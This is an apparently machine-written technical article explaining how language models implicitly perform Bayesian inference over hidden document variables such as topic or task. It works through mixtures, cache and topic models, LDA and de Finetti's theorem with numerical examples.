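# Implicit Bayesian inference over latent document variables in language modeling

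## A language model as a predictor of documents with hidden causes

Implicit Bayesian inference over latent document variables is a theory of what a language model does when it predicts text. A document such as a football report, a recipe or a letter usually has the same topic, genre and author throughout. These latent variables, or hidden causes, affect the choice of words everywhere in the document, even if the text never states them. According to the theory, a model trained to predict the next word in many such documents learns to infer their hidden causes from the words so far, as Bayes' rule prescribes, without being programmed to do so.

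A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it takes the tokens so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numerical parameters of the network, to give higher probability to the tokens that actually follow. They minimize the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With logarithms to base 2, a token given probability 1/2 adds one bit to the loss, and a token given probability 1/1000 adds about ten. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the loss summed over a whole document is also the length of the file one would get by compressing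 the document with the model's predictions.

### The mixture

Suppose that every document comes about in two steps. A random draw first fixes a value θ, with probability p(θ). A source, meaning the process that belongs to that θ, then generates the document x with probability p(x | θ). The quantity θ is the document variable. It may stand for a topic, an author or a task, it stays fixed for the whole document, and no reader observes it directly. The distribution p(θ) is the prior. Summing over all the ways in which a document could have arisen gives a mixture:

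p(x) = Σ_θ p(θ) p(x | θ)

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from this set-up and calls θ a concept. One of its examples is the encyclopedia biography, which tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, whoever the person is.

Describing text with hidden causes is a modeling choice. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar, where the last few words alone would allow "three course menu" as a continuation and only the much earlier word "bar" makes it less likely. A statistician can model this as a long-range dependence between words, or can give each document a hidden context that changes the probability of every word in it. The two descriptions can assign the same probabilities to the same texts, but the hidden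 variable is simpler because one quantity accounts for many dependences between distant words.

The prediction for the next token follows from the definition of conditional probability. Divide the probability of the context with the next token attached by the probability of the context alone:

p(next | context) = Σ_θ p(θ) p(context | θ) p(next | context, θ) / p(context)

By Bayes' rule, p(θ) p(context | θ) / p(context) is the posterior p(θ | context), the probability of θ after reading the context. Hence

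p(next | context) = Σ_θ p(next | context, θ) p(θ | context)

The right-hand side is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the sources' predictions using the posterior as weights. Each new token multiplies the weight of each source θ by the probability that source gave to the token, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. The predictions therefore adapt to the document even though the mixture is fixed.

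### Why log loss leads to the average

The expected log loss of any predictor q on the training distribution is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the text, which no predictor can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true conditional probabilities p to q, which measures the average number of extra bits needed to encode the text with q instead of p. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so a predictor minimizes expected loss only if it outputs p(next | context) in every context that can occur. By the identity above, p(next | context) equals the posterior average, so the ideal predictor outputs the posterior predictive distribution.

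*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out this argument for sequence predictors in general, before large language models made it topical. It stresses that the loss depends on the sampled sequences and not on θ. Training provides no label for the source, so a predictor can lower its loss only by using the earlier part of a sequence to narrow down where the sequence came from.

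Not knowing θ in advance adds little to the ideal predictor's loss. Let θ₀ be the true value. The mixture includes the true source with weight p(θ₀), so p(x) is at least p(θ₀) p(x | θ₀). Taking logarithms shows that the ideal predictor loses at most −log p(θ₀) more over the entire document than a predictor that had θ₀ from the start. With a thousand equally likely sources, this bound is about ten bits, however long the document is. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) works out how the extra loss is distributed across the document for random topics that each draw words independently. The loss at a given position is the average entropy of the topics plus a divergence due to uncertainty about the topic, and this divergence decays exponentially. The context length needed to identify the right topic among D candidates grows only as log D.

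### Two sources and three words of text

Suppose there are two equally likely sources, one of sports reports and one of financial reports. At each position, the sports source produces the word "goal" with probability 0.04 and "market" with probability 0.01. The financial source produces "goal" with probability 0.01 and "market" with probability 0.04. All other words have the same probability under both sources, and each source draws its words independently.

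Before any text, the ideal predictor gives "market" a probability of 0.025, the average of 0.01 and 0.04. The word "goal" is four times as likely under the sports source, so each occurrence multiplies the odds of sports by four, and each "market" divides them by four.

| Context | Odds, sports to finance | Probability of "goal" next | Probability of "market" next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
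| goal | 4 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| goal goal | 16 to 1 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| goal goal market | 4 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.016 |

After "goal goal" the posterior probability of sports is 16/17, and the predicted probability of "market" is (16/17)(0.01) + (1/17)(0.04), or about 0.012. Neither source uses that probability. It reflects the remaining uncertainty about the source, and would fall towards 0.01 with more sports vocabulary. The hidden source also makes the words dependent. Each source draws its words independently, but if the source is unknown, one "goal" makes another more likely. The order of the words does not affect their joint probability here, a property called exchangeability.

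Using the context reduces the loss only modestly here. If a predictor ignored the context and always assigned probability 0.025 to each of the two words, its loss after "goal goal" would be only about 0.01 bits per token higher on average. Real documents contain far more telling words than this toy example, but training still rewards inference about θ only to the extent that θ changes the next-token probabilities.

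### What a summary of the context has to keep

In the example a predictor has no need to store the text. It is enough to keep s, the number of times "goal" has occurred minus the number of times "market" has. The odds are 4 to the power s, and the next-token probabilities follow from the odds. A summary S of this kind is a predictive sufficient statistic, which means that

p(next | context) = p(next | S(context))

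for every context that can occur. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, use this definition to say what the internal activations of a perfect next-token predictor should contain. When a source draws its tokens independently, the posterior over θ is itself sufficient. For ordinary prose it is not, because the next word also depends on where the sentence has got to, and a predictor has to keep that local information as well.

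A summary of the context fails if it is the same for two contexts with different next-token distributions, because no later processing of it can get both predictions right. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives an example in which the summary merges two equally likely contexts whose correct predictions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The best available prediction is then (0.5, 0.5), which has an expected loss about 0.53 bits above the ideal. If the final stage of the model outputs (0.6, 0.4) instead, the loss rises by about another 0.03 bits. Better use of the summary can remove only the 0.03 bits. A high loss alone therefore does not show whether a model failed to keep the evidence about θ or kept it and used it badly.

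Sufficiency is also a weaker requirement than it may look, because it concerns only the next token and not the whole future of the document, as Hong (2026) points out in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*. If two sources agree about the next word but differ a page later, a sufficient summary may omit the difference for now. Sufficiency also does not determine the form of the summary. The count difference s and the posterior probability of the sports source carry the same information, since either can be computed from the other, and Hong proves this equivalence more generally for invertible linear changes of coordinates. Ortega and colleagues add that the training objective does not require the smallest sufficient summary, so a network may carry a good deal of information it does not need.

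### What "implicit" means, and how much one may claim

An explicit Bayesian program would contain a list of sources, a prior over them and an instruction to multiply and rescale. A language model contains none of these. Its code describes matrix operations, its training data are plain text, and no variable is named θ. The inference is "implicit" in that the model's predictions still match the average over θ, whether the network computes something equivalent to that average or only produces the same outputs. A lookup table with one entry for each value of s, for instance, would reproduce every prediction in the example above without representing sports or finance. Ortega and colleagues wrote cautiously that such systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model, though they also described Bayesian updates going on "under the hood". Xie and colleagues brought the term to language models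 to explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

It helps to keep apart a mathematical, a behavioral and a representational claim, in rising order of strength.

The mathematical claim is that the ideal predictor's outputs equal a Bayesian average over θ. This is a theorem for any mixture, and one can write any distribution over documents as a mixture in many ways. For example, θ could be the complete document, so that each source produces a single text with certainty. "Inferring θ" would then only mean listing the texts that begin with the words seen so far. The theory becomes interesting when the sources are much simpler than the documents, and few enough or regular enough for a learner to acquire. The main proofs of Xie and colleagues concern the mathematical claim, since they assume a model that fits the pretraining distribution exactly.

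The behavioral claim, that a trained network's outputs come close to the Bayesian average, has to be tested empirically. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, say that the network must be expressive enough and the training must converge. They list limited data, imperfect optimization and inputs unlike the training text as reasons why a real model might fall short. The Bayesian average also depends on the prior. Cagnetta and Christensen trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on documents from a fixed set of topics, in one case 512 topics over a vocabulary of 32 words. With little training data, the networks came close to a rule that adds one to each word's count in the context and normalizes, which is the correct Bayesian answer if every possible topic is equally likely beforehand.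 They moved to the average over the actual 512 topics only when the training tokens outnumbered the probabilities that define the topics. Both rules are Bayesian, so a finding that a network "behaves like a Bayesian" is incomplete unless it specifies the prior.

The strongest claim, the representational one, is that the network encodes the posterior, or something equivalent to it, in its internal activations and produces its predictions from that encoding. Good predictions alone cannot establish this, as the lookup table shows, so Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, also examined the networks' internal states. They trained LSTMs, an older kind of network with a running memory, on simple prediction and choice tasks with known optimal solutions, and found behavior almost indistinguishable from the optimum. They then fitted maps between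 the networks' memory states and the sufficient statistics of the optimal solution. The maps fit well, but on the measure of how closely the states matched, trained networks often did no better than untrained ones. They suspect this is because a random network's memory already retains some information about its recent inputs, from which a flexible enough map can recover the counts.

Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test, a linear probe, which is a small classifier that can do little computation of its own. They trained transformers on points scattered uniformly inside a hidden rectangle, one of 784 candidates. From the activations, the probe identified the right rectangle in 87% of cases after 20 points and in 99.5% after 50. This is respectable evidence that the information is present in an accessible form, but it does not show that the network uses it, and Hong is right to call such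 probes evidence and not proof. To show that the network uses the information, an experimenter has to change the encoding and observe the output. In the two-source example, the experimenter would take a network that has read "goal goal", change its activations to what they would be after "market market", and check whether the probability of "market" rises from 0.012 to 0.038.

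## Topic, mixture and cache models before transformers

Before neural networks became standard, researchers who wanted a language model to adapt to its document had to specify the document variable themselves. The standard model of the time, the n-gram model, predicts the next word from the few words just before it, using frequencies from a training corpus. Wallach (2008), in *Structured Topic Models for Language*, gives the example of "I'll be in the", which is likely to continue with "pub" in an email about weekend plans and with "office" in an email about a business meeting. A trigram model uses only the two preceding words, "in the", so it makes the same prediction in both emails.

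Researchers measured progress in perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average log loss in bits per word. A model with a perplexity of 100 does as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over 100 words at every step, and halving the perplexity saves one bit per word. The scores below come from different corpora, vocabularies and baselines, so only comparisons within a single experiment mean much.

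### Caches

Suppose that in the training corpus "man" followed "the old" 10% of the time and "band" followed it 1% of the time. If the last few sentences have mentioned a band several times and no man at all, "band" is now the better guess, but a trigram model still prefers "man" by ten to one. Kuhn (1988), in *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition*, used this example to argue for a remedy borrowed from computer hardware, where a small fast memory called a cache holds recently used data. A cache language model keeps a buffer of recent words and mixes two predictions. Tiedemann (2010) gives the usual form:

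P(w | history) = (1 − λ) P_background(w | history) + λ P_cache(w | history)

The background model is normally an n-gram model. The cache prediction is often just the relative frequency of w among the last 100 to 5,000 words. The formula has no θ and instead uses these recent frequencies as a proxy for whatever distinguishes this text from the average one.

Kuhn's version predicted the next word's part of speech from the two preceding parts of speech, then predicted a word within that class. It kept a separate cache of 200 words for each of 19 common parts of speech. On a test text of 230,598 words, the cache cut perplexity from 332 to 107, a reduction of about 1.6 bits per word. Later work usually cites the journal article that presented the model, *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition* (Kuhn and de Mori, 1990).

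That gain overstates how much a cache helps, because the baseline used only the parts of speech of the preceding words and was easy to beat. The test text also grouped samples by category, such as press reports or love stories, so words cached from earlier documents could help predict later ones. Kuhn pointed this out himself. Clarkson and Robinson later added a cache to an ordinary trigram model, with each word's influence decaying exponentially over time, and reported a 14% reduction in perplexity on text from several domains. This is about 0.2 bits per word and is probably a fairer estimate of how much a cache helped.

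Kuhn had expected caches to help mainly with nouns and verbs, which come in bursts, and hardly at all with function words such as prepositions, but the fitted cache weights showed the opposite pattern. The best λ was 0.40 for singular nouns, 0.92 for prepositions and 1.00 for the class containing only "he" and "she". He tentatively suggested that 200 recent cases are plenty for estimating the frequencies of two words but far too few for thousands of nouns. In a preliminary trial reported in *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, the next noun was among the last 200 nouns only 26% of the time, compared with 65% for prepositions. The right cache weight therefore depends on how much data the cache holds relative to how many word frequencies must be estimated, and Bayes' rule makes this dependence exact.

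### A cache derived from Bayes' rule

Let the document variable θ be the document's own word distribution, a list of probabilities θ_w that has one entry for each word in the vocabulary and sums to one. The source draws every word independently from θ. Since θ can now vary continuously, the prior is a density and the sum over θ becomes an integral. The usual choice of prior is the Dirichlet distribution:

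p(θ) ∝ Π_w θ_w^(α m_w − 1)

Here m is the average word distribution across documents, and the concentration α controls how close each document's word distribution is to m. When α is large, all documents use words in nearly the same proportions.

Suppose the context has n words and w occurs n_w times among them. The probability of the context given θ is Π_w θ_w^(n_w). Multiplying by the prior adds the exponents:

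p(θ | context) ∝ Π_w θ_w^(n_w + α m_w − 1)

The posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with n_w + α m_w in place of α m_w. To predict the next word, average θ_w over this posterior. The mean of a Dirichlet distribution is each parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and here they sum to n + α. So

p(w | context) = (n_w + α m_w) / (n + α)

This is the Dirichlet-multinomial predictive distribution. The prior has the same effect as reading α imaginary words before the document began, of which α m_w were w. The add-one rule that Cagnetta and Christensen's transformers approximated is the special case where α m_w = 1 for every word w.

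Splitting the fraction in two gives

p(w | context) = [n / (n + α)] (n_w / n) + [α / (n + α)] m_w

The first term contains the relative frequency of w in the text so far, which is a cache prediction, and the second contains a fixed word distribution. The formula is thus a cache model with λ = n / (n + α), so a cache of this kind is exact Bayesian inference about a hidden word distribution.

If α = 100 and a word with a base rate of 0.001 has occurred three times in 200 words, its probability is (3 + 0.1) / (200 + 100), or about 0.0103, ten times the base rate. This is a weighted average of the word's relative frequency in the cache, 0.015, with weight 2/3, and its base rate, with weight 1/3. If the word had not occurred at all, its probability would have fallen to 0.1/300, a third of the base rate, because 200 words without it are mild evidence that it is rarer than usual in this document.

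The derivation also specifies how the cache weight should grow as the cache fills. Kuhn suggested that it should grow, but he used a weight of zero until a cache contained five words and a constant weight after that. With α = 100, the formula gives a weight of about 0.05 after five words, 0.5 after 100 and 0.67 after 200. When Kuhn gave all his caches the same weight, 0.7 worked best among the values he tried, which corresponds to an α of about 86 for a full cache of 200 words.

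The result is exact only if the base distribution is fixed and every earlier word in the document counts equally, but practical cache models usually mix the cache with a trigram model whose predictions change at every word. A cache that drops or discounts old words discards evidence if θ is fixed, and makes sense only if word use drifts. Under the result's assumptions, the words are exchangeable, as in the two-source example, and de Finetti's theorem connects exchangeability to hidden variables in general.

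α must also be estimated from data. Wallach chooses α and m to maximize the probability of the training texts, averaged over θ. She also shows how MacKay and Peto used the same formula in 1995 to smooth n-gram models. They counted the words that follow a given word anywhere in the corpus, so each hidden distribution belonged to a preceding word rather than a document.

### From repeated words to topics

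The Dirichlet cache doesn't account for relationships between words. Reading "goal" raises the probability of "goal" and lowers that of every other word by the same factor, including "penalty" and "goalkeeper". Kuhn speculated that people spend their day in vocabulary "islands", groups of words that tend to occur together, so a few words from an island should make all its other words more probable. Topic models formalize this idea.

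The simplest version uses the discrete mixture from the previous section. In the 1990s Iyer and Ostendorf sorted training text into a small number of topics and used an n-gram model of each topic as a source. θ is then a single topic label, fixed within each sentence. They reported 21% lower perplexity than a single n-gram model on business news, and a further 14% reduction from adding caches to the mixture. Clarkson and Robinson also built one model per topic and fitted the mixing weights to the style of the text at hand. Their mixture cut perplexity by 24% from a trigram baseline, while their cache cut it by 14%, which suggests that related words carried information that repetition alone missed. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) listed both caches and sentence mixtures among the established improvements to n-gram models.

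In 1999, Gildea and Hofmann replaced the single label with a list of topic proportions, θ. Each word comes from one of several topics, and θ gives each topic's share of the document's words. They learned each topic's word distribution from training documents by expectation maximization, which alternates between guessing the topic of each word and re-estimating the probabilities from those guesses. At prediction time, they held these distributions fixed and re-estimated only the proportions from the words so far. This yields a single best estimate of θ rather than the full Bayesian average. Perplexity was lower than with earlier topic models, but speech recognition errors did not fall.

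### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Blei, Ng and Jordan supplied the missing prior in 2003. Their model, latent Dirichlet allocation or LDA, became the standard topic model. In the version that Wallach sets out, it generates a collection of documents as follows:

1. For each topic t, draw a word distribution φ_t from a Dirichlet distribution. All documents share these topics.
2. For each document, draw topic proportions θ from another Dirichlet distribution.
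3. For each word position in that document, draw a topic z from θ, then draw the word from φ_z.

Blei, Ng and Jordan also drew the length of each document at random before its words, a step that has no bearing on the rest. Averaging over the unobserved topic z at a position gives the probability of a word under a known θ:

p(w | θ) = Σ_t θ_t φ_t(w)

The document variable is thus a blend of sources. In the previous section, the sports and finance sources gave "goal" probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01. A document about the finances of football clubs might mix them in proportions of 0.7 and 0.3, which would make its probability of "goal" 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.031, however long the document is. If each document had only one source, a prediction of 0.031 could only reflect uncertainty about the source, and further reading would move it towards 0.04 or 0.01.

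This flexibility makes inference hard. If the topic of each word were known, the Dirichlet-multinomial formula would give the predictive probability of topic t as (n_t + α m_t) / (n + α), where n_t is the number of words from topic t in the document. But the topics are hidden, and a 200-word document with 100 topics has 100^200 possible assignments, so researchers use approximations. Gibbs sampling, a common one, repeatedly goes through the words and redraws each word's topic given all the other assignments. The probability of drawing a topic is proportional to its share of the document times the word's frequency in that topic, so the assignments gradually become consistent with one another. Next-word prediction requires some such approximation at every position, and Wallach devised a left-to-right algorithm for this.

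Blei, Ng and Jordan reported that LDA had lower perplexity on held-out documents than a mixture model with one topic per document. They compared only models that ignore word order, so their results don't show how LDA would compare with a trigram model. Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues (2013) note in *Learning Topic Models and Latent Bayesian Networks Under Expansion Constraints* that LDA's Dirichlet prior cannot express arbitrary correlations between topics, such as the tendency of documents about genetics to discuss medicine too.

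The word "topic" is also too precise a name for θ. Ehara (2026), in *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts*, observes that θ absorbs any persistent variation that word frequencies can express, including genre, register and style. Ehara inferred topic proportions from the content words in one half of a document and used them to predict the other half's Flesch–Kincaid grade, a readability score based on sentence length and syllables per word. The correlation was 0.78 on one English corpus and 0.88 on another. Much of what persists from one half to the other is simple, though, since the topic prediction added almost nothing on the first corpus, and little on the second, once Ehara accounted for genre and the average syllable count of the content words.

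### Adding word order

LDA ignores word order, so it gives the same probability to Wallach's examples "the department chair couches offers" and "the chair department offers couches". Order matters even for finding the topic, because "department" before "chair" suggests university administration rather than furniture. Users of LDA also tend to delete words such as "of" and "that" before fitting it, but a language model has to predict those words.

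Griffiths, Steyvers, Blei and Tenenbaum combined topics with syntax in 2005 by using a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random from word to word and determines which words are likely. The states behaved like grammatical classes, and in one of them LDA chose the word. The model therefore had one θ per document and one state per word, and they inferred both with Gibbs sampling. They claimed that it was competitive with models of syntax at labeling parts of speech and with topic models at classifying documents, and did not present it mainly as a way to lower perplexity.

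Wallach's model made each word depend on both the topic and the preceding word. It predicted text better than LDA and a trigram model of the MacKay and Peto type. But with W words and T topics, it has W × T × (W − 1) free probabilities, or about ten billion for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 100 topics. Most of those combinations never occur in any training corpus, so the prior has to supply their probabilities. Using the two preceding words would multiply the number of free probabilities by another 10,000.

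### Topics inside recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network avoids such tables. It reads one word at a time, keeps a vector of numbers as its memory, and uses the same weights for every context and topic. In 2012, Mikolov and Zweig gave such a network the topic proportions θ as an extra input. A separate LDA program inferred θ from a block of preceding text, and the network learned how to use it. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, perplexity fell from 124.7 to 113.7.

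TopicRNN (Dieng et al., 2017) trained a topic model and a recurrent network together. Its topic vector θ has a Gaussian prior, and a second network estimates the posterior over θ from the document's word counts, excluding function words. The vector adds to the score of each candidate word, except where a learned switch marks the next word as a function word. With a recurrent network the same size as Mikolov and Zweig's, TopicRNN reached a perplexity of about 112, so joint training added little to the gain from LDA.

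The topic input improved the recurrent network by about 9%, whereas topic mixtures had improved n-gram models by more than 20%. The corpora differ too much for a strict comparison, but a smaller gain would be expected. Unlike an n-gram model, a recurrent network has a memory, and training it to minimize log loss already favors keeping evidence about the document there. An external topic vector partly duplicates that evidence.

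None of the explicit versions of θ could capture persistent causes that don't affect word frequencies. Suppose a worksheet uses an invented symbol for addition (2 # 3 = 5, 4 # 1 = 5, 6 # 2 = 8). The symbol's meaning stays fixed and determines every answer, but a cache would mainly raise the probability of 5, and LDA would at best detect a document about arithmetic. These models would also miss the alphabetical order of a list, or how a review's verdict depends on which adjective follows "not". To capture such causes in an explicit model, a researcher would have to anticipate each one and write a source for it.

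A recurrent network can in principle learn topic and word-repetition patterns from the text, but it has to compress the whole context into one fixed-size vector. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each position direct access to all earlier tokens in the context window. It can raise the probability of a recent word, as a cache does, and can also use what preceded that word and how it related to its neighbors. Separate caches and topic inputs therefore became mostly unnecessary in general language modeling. LDA represents topic proportions explicitly, whereas researchers have to recover the equivalent from a transformer's activations.

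## Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The topic models of the last section assume a hidden θ and derive predictions from it. De Finetti's theorem instead starts from the observable data and shows that if reordering them does not change their probability, they behave as if a hidden θ had been drawn first. Text lacks this symmetry, which would have made it possible to derive a document variable from the statistics of text instead of assuming one. Much of this section is about how far the theorem's conclusion holds anyway.

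### Exchangeability without independence

*An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (Kirsch, 2018) gives the standard definitions. A finite sequence is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first N items are exchangeable for every N.

Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, because the order of the factors in a product does not matter. The converse is false. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014), in *Learning the ergodic decomposition*, use a rule that gives any particular sequence of k coin tosses with d heads the probability

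1 / [(k + 1) × C(k, d)]

where C(k, d) is the number of ways to place d heads among k tosses. Only the number of heads matters, so the sequence is exchangeable. But heads-heads-tails has probability 1/12, and the same sequence with another head attached has probability 1/20. After heads-heads-tails, the probability of another head is therefore 12/20, or 3/5, whereas before the first toss it was 1/2. In general, dividing successive probabilities gives (d + 1)/(k + 2), which is the add-one rule again. The rule contains no hidden coin, yet its predictions are those of someone learning a coin's bias.

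De Finetti's theorem can fail for finite sequences. If one red and one black card are shuffled and turned over, red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable, but the first card determines the second. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, repeat Diaconis's proof that no hidden variable can make the two cards independent and identically distributed. Suppose one did, and θ is the probability of red given that variable. Two reds never occur, so the average of θ² is zero and θ must always be 0. But two blacks never occur either, so θ must also always be 1, which is a contradiction. The pair also cannot be the start of a longer exchangeable sequence in two colors, because every two cards would have to differ, and among any three cards at least two match.

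### The theorem and its predictive form

Around 1930, Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable binary sequence is a mixture of independent sequences. In general form, and with the prior written as a density for simplicity,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(θ) p(x₁ | θ) ⋯ p(xₙ | θ) dθ

for every n. Each θ is a probability distribution over single items, and there is only one prior p(θ) that fits a given exchangeable sequence.

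An urn argument shows where θ comes from. Given how often each item occurs in an exchangeable sequence of n items, all arrangements with those counts are equally likely, so the first k items are like k balls drawn without replacement from an urn of n balls. If n is much larger than k, this is almost the same as drawing with replacement, where the draws are independent. The counts vary from one sequence to the next, and averaging over them gives a mixture of almost independent draws. As n grows without limit, the draws being mixed become exactly independent.

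Dividing the joint probability of n + 1 items by that of the first n, and applying Bayes' rule as in the first section, gives the prediction for the next item:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(xₙ₊₁ | θ) p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) dθ

This is the same posterior predictive distribution, derived without assuming a mixture. A predictor that assigns the correct probabilities to an infinite exchangeable sequence is averaging over some θ, whether or not its designer specified one.

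De Finetti extended the result to real numbers in 1937, and Hewitt and Savage extended it to much more general items in 1955. Their proof treats the exchangeable distributions as a convex set, which means that any average of two members is also a member. The independent sequences are its extreme points, the members that are not averages of others, and every other member is a mixture of them. *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) points out that some condition on the items is necessary, because the theorem can fail on irregular enough spaces. The theorem holds for tokens and finite strings of tokens. The generalization is useful for language because an "item" can be a whole sentence or a whole worked example.

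### What θ is, and what it need not be

In the urn argument, θ is the composition of the urn, so for an infinite sequence it is the list of long-run frequencies. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) states that, for a finite set of possible items, the predicted probability of each item and its relative frequency converge with probability one to the same random limit, and the prior is the distribution of that limit. Seeing the full infinite sequence would therefore determine θ. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, conclude that uncertainty about θ is the same as uncertainty about a long run of future observations.

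The theorem therefore does not establish that θ is a topic, an author or any other real cause. Suppose one journalist always writes about football and another always writes about banking. The two kinds of document have different word frequencies, and θ represents this difference, but we cannot tell from the sequence of words whether the person or the subject produced it.

Even if θ reflects topics, there may be several ways to divide it into topics. In the earlier example of a document that was 70% sports and 30% finance, the sports topic gave "goal" a probability of 0.04 and "market" 0.01, and the finance topic gave the reverse. The blend gave "goal" 0.031 and "market" 0.019. A sharper pair of topics, in which one gives "goal" 0.05 and "market" 0 and the other gives the reverse, produces exactly the same probabilities when blended 62% to 38%. Every other blend of the old topics also has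 an equivalent, so no amount of text from such documents could show which pair is correct. Anandkumar and colleagues therefore add a condition, which exchangeability does not supply, to prove that a learner can recover the topics. Roughly, the topics' vocabularies must not overlap too much: the number of distinct words that any group of topics can produce must be at least the number of topics in the group plus the size of the largest single-topic vocabulary.

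If θ does not have to make the items independent, it can be chosen in more ways. For a fair coin, θ could be the entire infinite sequence of tosses. Al-Najjar and Shmaya use this case to distinguish learning θ from learning to predict. Each toss rules out half of the remaining sequences, so the posterior closes in on the true θ. But the prediction for the next toss stays at 1/2 forever, while someone who knew θ would predict it with certainty. They call a decomposition learnable if the predictions approach those of someone who knows θ. The decomposition by hidden bias in the add-one example is learnable, since (d + 1)/(k + 2) tends to the coin's true bias. Requiring learnability excludes choices of θ that are useless for prediction, but a θ that meets the requirement is not necessarily a cause.

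### When the sequence is finite

The exact theorem requires an infinite sequence, but documents are finite. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) bounds the resulting error. If n items are exchangeable, even if they are not part of a longer exchangeable sequence, the probability of any event involving the first k items differs by at most k(k − 1)/(2n) from its probability under the closest mixture of independent draws. (The paper's formula lacks the 2 because it defines variation distance as twice the largest such difference.) If there are only c possible items, the difference is also at most ck/n.

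For ten coin tosses out of a thousand, the second bound is 0.02. It is of little use for tokens, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 it exceeds 1 unless the document is longer than 50,000 tokens. For an exchangeable document of 2,000 tokens, the first bound is about 0.02 for the first ten tokens and 0.61 for the first fifty. Diaconis and Freedman showed that neither rate can be improved in general. The two cards reach the first bound exactly. With k and n both 2, the bound is 1/2, and a mixture gives two different colors a probability of at most 1/2, while the true probability is 1.

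The error is largest when nothing repeats, as in a shuffle of n different objects. Ordinary words repeat, so the error for a shuffled document may be much smaller than the bound. If the document is the beginning of an infinite exchangeable sequence, the error is zero.

### Word order and the shuffled encyclopedia entry

Text is not exchangeable. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but have different probabilities, and most reorderings of a sentence are not English.

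This objection removes only the guarantee that a mixture with very simple sources exists. If documents do come from a mixture of sources, the ideal predictor outputs the posterior average of the sources' predictions, even if word order matters within each source. This identity does not require exchangeability.

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, accept that text is not exchangeable but argue that some of its properties, especially topic, depend little on word order. They use this claim to motivate their search for topic proportions in the activations of language models. The claim is plausible, since a reader who saw the words of an encyclopedia entry on Mount Etna in random order could still identify the subject from "lava", "crater" and "eruption". But they assert it without measuring how much evidence about topic is lost when the words are shuffled.

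Randomly shuffling any text makes it exchangeable, even a legal contract or a mathematical proof. The finite form of the theorem therefore applies to the shuffled entry in the example, but developers train language models on unshuffled entries. In the real entry, the word after "Mount" is very likely to be "Etna", and a source that draws words independently cannot reproduce this dependence.

The posterior over topics would also be wrong. Suppose "Mount" and "Etna" are each four times as likely in entries on volcanoes as in other entries, but always occur together. An exchangeable model counts them as two pieces of evidence and multiplies the odds that the entry is about volcanoes by 16. The correct factor is 4, because the second word adds no information once the first is known. So the reply gives a reason to expect a good predictor to track topic, and word counts are a reasonable approximation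 to the evidence. But the reply does not establish that the predictor's posterior equals that of LDA or any other model that ignores order.

### Larger units and the list of questions

One can also keep the words in order and exchange bigger pieces. Ye and Namkoong do not expect tokens to be exchangeable, but they do expect it of question-answer pairs. Take a list that gives countries and their capitals, one pair per line. Swapping two lines hardly changes the probability of the list, while swapping words within a line ruins it. With whole pairs as the items, θ is a distribution over complete pairs, which covers both the questions that tend to come up and the way to answer them. The prediction for a new answer is

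p(answer | question, earlier pairs) = ∫ p(answer | question, θ) p(θ | earlier pairs, question) dθ

This fits much better than the shuffled entry. The source can follow any rules of grammar within a pair, and θ is close to what people ordinarily call the task.

Whether actual lists are exchangeable is an empirical question. Textbook exercises get harder, and an answer may refer to the one before it. Items in a list also tend not to repeat. Zhang and McCoy's team give "apple, banana, cherry" as an example of text whose order does not matter, but after "apple, banana" a reader does not expect "apple" again. In a mixture of independent draws, seeing an item never makes it less likely to come next. The list is therefore more like the two cards than the coin, and only the finite theorem applies. If someone picks from 50 fruits without repeats, the bound is 0.06 for a list of three and a nearly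 useless 0.9 for a list of ten. In a quiz on capitals, the lack of repeats affects which country comes next much more than how to answer.

A trained network's predictions won't necessarily be exchangeable, even when the data are. Ye and Namkoong note that a transformer with positional embeddings, which encode each token's position, does not automatically treat reordered examples alike. They tried training on reordered data, penalizing differences between orders, and changing which earlier positions the network can attend to. The third method worked best in their deliberately simple synthetic tests.

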